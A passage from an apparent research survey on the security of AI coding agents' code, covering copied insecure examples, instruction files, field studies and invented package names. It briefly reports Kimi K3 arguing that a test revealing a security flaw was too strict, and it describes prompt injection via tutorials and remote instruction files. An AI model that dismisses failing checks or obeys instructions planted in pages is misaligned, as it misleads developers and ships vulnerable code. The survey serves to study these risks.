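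| Model | Found the flaw when asked to review | Cited similar vulnerable code when asked to explain | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, agents found the flaw in 69.9% of reviews. A review counted only if it identified the specific flaw, so a general warning about memory safety was not enough. In most cases, the agent could therefore detect a flaw that it had neither avoided nor mentioned.

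This does not mean that the agent was aware of the flaw while writing. A question about bugs gives it a new task, which is to examine the code for things that could go wrong. The engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study who asked his agent about remaining security concerns got a useful answer in the same way. People do sometimes use code they know is unsafe, as a few participants in Acar and colleagues' Android experiment did when they pasted it into their work.

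*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also reports that models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have produced. Reviewing the code after it is written is therefore a sensible precaution, and Sun and colleagues recommend it. But they requested reviews only of code that had the flaw. If an agent also reports serious bugs in most secure programs, a developer will have trouble telling which reports matter. The researchers also did not measure how often the agent would have repaired the flaw correctly.

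A coding agent can detect a security problem and still not fix it. Security experts who read failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that when one model, Kimi K3, ran its own tests, they sometimes revealed a security problem, but the model then generated arguments that the test was too strict.

In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three agents, all running the model Qwen3.6, a failed security test for code the agents had written. The agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws without breaking the program. In a new session, the agents received other tasks in which the same type of flaw could occur. They introduced it in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

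This result is less surprising than it would be for a person, because an agent starts a new session without the previous conversation. The agents could have saved the lesson in their instruction files or memory, but none did. When the earlier repair stayed in the conversation, the flaw's frequency fell from 36.7% to 13.9% in variants of the same problem, but it did not fall in different problems with the same type of flaw. The agents seem to have reused the particular repair, much as they reuse neighbouring code.

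Guo and colleagues also compared kinds of security advice. A one-line reminder lowered the rate only from 27.5% to 25.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a list of 218 published security principles did little better. A principle rewritten for the kind of code at hand, stating where it applies and what the code must ensure, lowered the rate to 16.7%. The reminder's weak effect contrasts with the large gains Wu and colleagues measured, but those gains varied greatly between models.

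### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their code, 76.5% of the explanations on average cited other code with a similar vulnerability. These explanations may not show why the flaws arose, because a model writes them afterwards, from a conversation that includes the files it opened. An agent could plausibly say that it followed the existing code whether or not that code led to the flaw. The researchers also did not report how often agents give the same explanation for secure code.

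*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* reports that agents sometimes called an attacker's instruction file suspicious and sometimes did not mention it, and that they wrote insecure code in both cases. The paper notes that neither response shows whether the file influenced the code.

Comparing the two versions of each project gives much better evidence of the cause, because only the similar code changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58 of 100 attempts when that code was insecure and in 9 of 100 when it was secure. So about 49 of the 58 failures, or 84%, would probably not have occurred if the similar code had been secure. Some of those 49 might still have occurred with no similar code at all, since secure code can prevent mistakes that an agent would otherwise make.

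The messages that agents write during a task are more informative than their later explanations. Before writing its code for the OpenSC task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was using the neighbouring code, and the two pieces of code match almost line by line. To find out where an agent's code came from, a developer should therefore compare it with the files the agent opened and treat the agent's explanation as a clue.

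### From 20 tasks to everyday projects

The 35-point gap was measured in 20 places where a dangerous mistake is possible and a close example is available, so it is not an estimate for ordinary programming. Sun and colleagues began with 1,507 known memory flaws and kept the 804 that were fixed by changing a single function. An automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of these, and the researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and used 20. The search suggests that places like these 20 are not rare, but most of an agent's work probably happens elsewhere.

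The researchers also edited the similar code so that one version of the project followed mostly secure patterns and the other mostly insecure ones. Real projects often contain both, and the experiment does not show which example an agent would choose. The neighbouring applications in the backend tasks were generated and may be tidier than a company's old code.

The agents had no network access, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time it tried to fetch the project's original source code, which it did in half of its attempts. With access, it might have found the corrected version or an old copy with the flaw. Some models may also have remembered the original code from training. The researchers could read only GLM 5.3's reasoning, which mentioned recalling the code in 64% of attempts. Memory can't explain the gap between the two versions of a project, because the model's training was the same for both,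 but it may have affected the rates themselves.

The experiment shows that agents follow insecure examples, but not whether they do so more often than people. People also copy code from their own projects, and nobody has given programmers the same tasks with secure and insecure code nearby.

Finally, each task was a single change. Sun and colleagues fear a cycle in which an agent copies a flaw, a developer accepts the code, and the next agent has one more bad example to follow. This is plausible, since five neighbours had a stronger effect than one. But secure examples spread too, and reviewers or security tools may catch some flaws before they become examples. Lin and colleagues also tested their planted examples only on single requests, so neither experiment shows whether a project becomes more or less secure over years of changes by agents.

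## What coding agents read and write in real projects

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues chose the code the agent would find near its task. In everyday work, what an agent reads depends on the project, the agent's search tools and the instructions developers have left for it.

### How code and documents reach an agent

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that runs its tools and assembles its context. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including those of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Most of the versions date from mid-2026.

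The eleven agents mostly search for exact text or for file names that fit a pattern. None of them finds code with embeddings, the method that most often retrieved vulnerable examples in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. An agent that has to set up an encrypted connection might search the project for `SSLContext` and get every line that contains this name, including line 6 of the empty TrustManager example. The results don't show which of the connections are secure.

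Built-in instructions also affect what an agent does with existing code. Claude Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode instruct the model to read code before editing it. This prevents blind changes, but it also puts the surrounding code, good or bad, into the context. Six of the systems instruct the model not to do more than the user asked. Mistral Vibe's version includes the rule "When fixing X, leave Y alone". Such a rule prevents unwanted edits but discourages an agent from repairing an insecure example it finds.

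Eight of the eleven support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. A developer can use it to connect a server that supplies documentation for the project's libraries. This gives the agent more current information than its training did, but official documentation can also contain insecure examples, as PyCrypto's did.

The context can fill up during a long task, and seven of the systems then have a model summarise the earlier conversation. If the summary leaves out a warning from a web page, the agent loses the warning, but the code it copied from that page stays in the project. Barbaste and colleagues studied how harnesses are designed rather than how they are used, so they give no figures for how often agents open forum answers.

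### What instruction files ask for

Harnesses load instruction files automatically. Codex, for example, joins the AGENTS.md files from the project's top folder down to the folder it is working in.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 GitHub repositories that had at least five stars and contributions from agents. In the content analysis, 75.9% of the files covered testing, 70.8% gave implementation details and 68.1% described the project's architecture, but only 14.8% covered security.

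Most projects therefore leave out the kind of instruction that made agents' code more secure in several experiments. The 14.8% figure doesn't measure how good the security instructions are, and an agent whose file has none may still receive them, since a developer can put them in the request itself.

It is unclear whether instruction files help agents finish their work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects. The agents attempted each task without an instruction file, with the file the project's developers had committed, and with an agent-generated file. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2 points, but either change could be due to chance. Generated files also had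 no clear effect on a second set of 300 tasks from popular projects, which had no developer-written files. Across both sets, instruction files increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average.

The agents did follow the instructions, and the extra cost came partly from additional testing and exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit these files to requirements the agent would not find elsewhere in the project. A security rule for a particular kind of code fits that description well. The experiment can't show whether such a rule works, because it measured success only with functional tests.

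### When a page is both an example and an instruction

A developer knows that a forum answer comes from a stranger with no authority over the project. A model receives that answer as text in the same context as the user's request and the instruction file. Tutorials contain many instructions, such as "add this line" or "run this first", and an agent has the tools to carry them out immediately. It may therefore treat a page as instructions to follow as well as an example to adapt.

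Suppose a tutorial on test servers begins with a command that turns off certificate checks for the whole machine. A developer who only wants the connection code might skip that step, but an agent might run the command before copying the code. The person who set the task would see only that the connection works.

Attackers can exploit the same confusion through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a page or file. Hermes, one of the eleven harnesses, scans instruction files for typical signs of prompt injection and blocks any file that contains them. But the scan is not designed to block a well-meant tutorial that contains bad advice.

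Some systems let web pages serve as instructions by design. OpenCode, for example, can load instruction files from a web address, so whoever controls that address can change how agents work in a project without the change appearing in the project's history. Barbaste and colleagues did not test how often agents obey the pages they read, and the danger from ordinary tutorials is still a hypothesis.

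### Security warnings in agents' code

To study the code agents write in real projects, researchers first have to identify it. Some tools mark their commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a project. Claude Code, for instance, can add a line naming Claude as a co-author.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used such marks to find 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysers on the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. They found 22,687 new security problems in 5,142 of the commits (1.7%). The AI tools introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed.

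The most common warning, with 8,677 cases, was possible path traversal where the code joins parts of a file path, as line 3 of the Node.js file server does. A warning of this kind doesn't show that a visitor controls the path. The same is true of this line, which Copilot added to a network tool:

```python
subprocess.run("systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service 2>/dev/null", shell=True)
```

The analyser flagged `shell=True`, but the command here is a fixed string, so a visitor can't change it. The line would become dangerous if someone later built the command from outside input. In a Microsoft project, by contrast, Copilot wrote code that put a user-supplied table name straight into a database command, and the code stayed there for several weeks. The study counts dangerous code and merely risky code together.

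Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported problems by hand and judged about 86% to be real. But nearly 90% of all the reported problems concerned code quality, such as unused variables, so this check is weak evidence of how accurate the security warnings were. About 23% of all the problems were still in the projects when the study ended.

### Comparisons with human code

Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because developers can use AI without leaving any sign of it. Three other studies attempted a comparison.

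Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used data on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines in 8,933 of them for text patterns typical of eight CWE classes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed commits in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and checked them with Semgrep, a static analyser. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and used CodeQL to compare the code those comments referred to with human code of similar length from the same project.

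| Study | Sign that AI wrote the code | Human code for comparison | Result for AI code | Result for human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | An agent opened the pull request | Pull requests that people opened | 2.9% had an insecure pattern | 4.6% |
| Xia and Miller | Author name, e-mail address or signature | Unmarked commits in the same projects | 1.14 warnings per line, relative to human code | 1 |
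| Mao and colleagues | A comment in the code | Code from before the project's first known AI commit | 10.0 warnings per 1,000 lines | 13.6 |

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Kraishan's 2.9% and 4.6% are shares of pull requests, and a larger pull request has more lines that could contain an insecure pattern. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible. Claude Code had the highest share, with insecure patterns in 9.5% of its pull requests, but half of these changed 495 lines or more, compared with 52 lines for people.

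The severity of the warnings also matters. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code had 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings per line as human code. Mao and colleagues found about 0.5 high-risk warnings per 1,000 lines in each group. Nearly half of all their warnings were about unused code, which is rarely dangerous, so their totals of 10.0 and 13.6 are a poor measure of security.

All three comparisons also depend on rules that can be badly wrong. An early version of Kraishan's pattern for path traversal matched harmless import lines and inflated the count about 150-fold before it was corrected. No text pattern would reliably catch the flaw in the profile page from Bappy and colleagues' study, where a single line took the user's identity from the wrong place.

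### Uncertain authors and selected projects

The marks that identify AI code are usually right. Liu and colleagues confirmed all 99 of the marked commits they could check, and Mao and colleagues confirmed 98 of 100 files and 87 of 100 functions. But these checks can't find unmarked AI code. In Xia and Miller's study, such code would count as human, which would make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

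Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by taking their human code from before each project's first known AI commit, but that code is older, and the project's standards may have changed since. ChatGPT was the most common tool in their sample, so much of the AI code probably came from people pasting a chatbot's answers rather than from agents.

A mark doesn't prove that an agent wrote every line either, since a developer may have edited the code before committing it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for agents' work in published security fixes, therefore describes the fixes it finds as candidates and doesn't claim that an agent wrote them.

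Developers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they reserve login systems and encryption for themselves, human code will get more security warnings even if people are as careful as agents. Kraishan took human pull requests only from projects that also had agents' pull requests, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. The study's data are from 2025, and companies have replaced the models several times since then.

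The differences between agents and people are therefore too small and inconsistent to show that either group writes more secure code in public projects. None of these studies covers private code, so their results are weak evidence about it. If agents make mistakes about as often as people but write much more code, the total number of flaws will still grow.

### The same flaw in unrelated programs

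Agents tend to introduce a few familiar types of security flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 from agents. Even these introduced recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and path traversal. People make the same mistakes, so this does not show that models repeat themselves.

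Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications such as shops and blogs. For each model, they ran static analysers on some of the applications and recorded which flaws appeared alongside which visible features. In Claude 4.5 Opus's applications, for example, predictable random numbers often appeared alongside a login page. They then used these records to predict the flaws in each model's other applications from their visible features alone.

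The predictions included at least one flaw that CodeQL had found for 69% of the new applications, and at least one that Semgrep had found for 73%. The same number of randomly chosen flaws did so for only 10% and 20%, respectively. The predictions also worked for kinds of application that the researchers had left out of the records. For example, a model that wrote an insecure login for a shop was likely to write a similar one for a blog.

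Much of the predictive power came from flaws that several models share. When the researchers used another model's records, the average share of Semgrep's findings that they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, from about 62% to 46%, as implied by the published ratio. Human programmers might share these flaws too, but the study had no human-written applications for comparison. The evidence also comes from test applications, and a manual check found that 18% of the CodeQL warnings and 26% of the Semgrep warnings were not genuine insecure patterns.

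None of the field studies traced a flaw repeated across unrelated public projects to a single model, and doing so would be difficult. Researchers could find the empty TrustManager in thousands of apps because the code was nearly identical each time, but a model can make the same mistake with different code. In the sample by Mao and colleagues, 13% of the lines in AI-written files also occurred in another file, compared with 27% for human code. A search for code clones could therefore miss many repeated flaws.

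An attacker who knows which model built a website could generate similar sites, look for flaws in them and try the same attacks on the real one. The attacker wouldn't need to see the real site's source code or generate code that matches it.

### Package names that models invent

Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and most programs use them. Copying from a real page normally doesn't cause this error, because the writer of a working tutorial must have installed the package, so its name was real at the time.

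An attacker can register a malicious package under a name the model invented. Anyone with an e-mail address can do this, and neither registry reviews new packages before publishing them. If a developer then installs the package the model suggested, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) used 576,000 code samples from 16 models to measure how often models refer to packages that don't exist. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models were to nonexistent packages, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the one open model's rate was close to those of the commercial models.

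All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, so a single malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Fifty-four of the names differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that some come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, which models mistake for the real one. If so, a harmless tutorial could lead a model to suggest a malicious package.

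Attackers have rarely used these invented package names so far. People had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers away. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware.

Studies can easily overcount invented names because the name used to import a package can differ from the package's own name. For example, `import yaml` is correct Python, although the package is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier list of names that all five models invented included 26 correct names of this kind. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a developer's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package references as invented, but half of the 179 were names that exist on PyPI.

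Churilov tested single answers rather than agents. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error message and can look for the right name, so agents may leave fewer invented names in finished code. But the agent won't get that error if an attacker has already registered the invented name.

### Who checks agents' code

Companies report that agents write a large share of their code. Xia and Miller cite a figure of 75% of new code at Google. They also cite a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, 67% of whom said agents wrote over half of their organisation's code each week. These figures are self-reported and don't show how much of the code anyone reviewed.

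Estimates of how many public projects use AI coding tools vary widely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a study estimating that about 29% of GitHub repositories used coding agents in February 2026. Liu and colleagues cite GitHub's own count of 1.1 million public repositories that used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. That is less than 1% of the 180 million repositories covered by the census in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). Growth over a few months can hardly explain the gap, so the 29% probably describes a much narrower group of projects.

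In one of Anthropic's public projects, a compiler, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Liu and colleagues doubt that people thoroughly review all the code when so much arrives so quickly.

In Kraishan's data, the share of pull requests with a recorded review varies widely between agents. Projects accepted 83% of Codex's 21,799 pull requests, but only 5.4% of the 21,799 have a recorded review, so at least 93% of the accepted ones had none. Some developers may have read the code before the pull request existed, or accepted their own agent's work without recording a review. About half of Copilot's pull requests had a recorded review, with an average of 3.6 reviews by people and 4.0 by automated tools. The data contain no reviews of human pull requests, so they can't show whether agents' code gets less attention than people's.

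Another possible sign of checking is how often developers undo a change. Within 90 days, they had undone 6.1% of Codex's accepted pull requests, 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin, and 11.5% of those from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also reports that developers undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. These rates are weak signs of security, because developers have little reason to undo insecure code that works.

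Projects that skip review seem to have more trouble with agents' code later. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance burden of a project's agents' code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes the project accepted without review. Such projects may also have fewer maintainers or weaker tests, so the lack of review may not be the cause. Reviews also don't necessarily cover security, which few of the people Lyu and colleagues surveyed explicitly checked.
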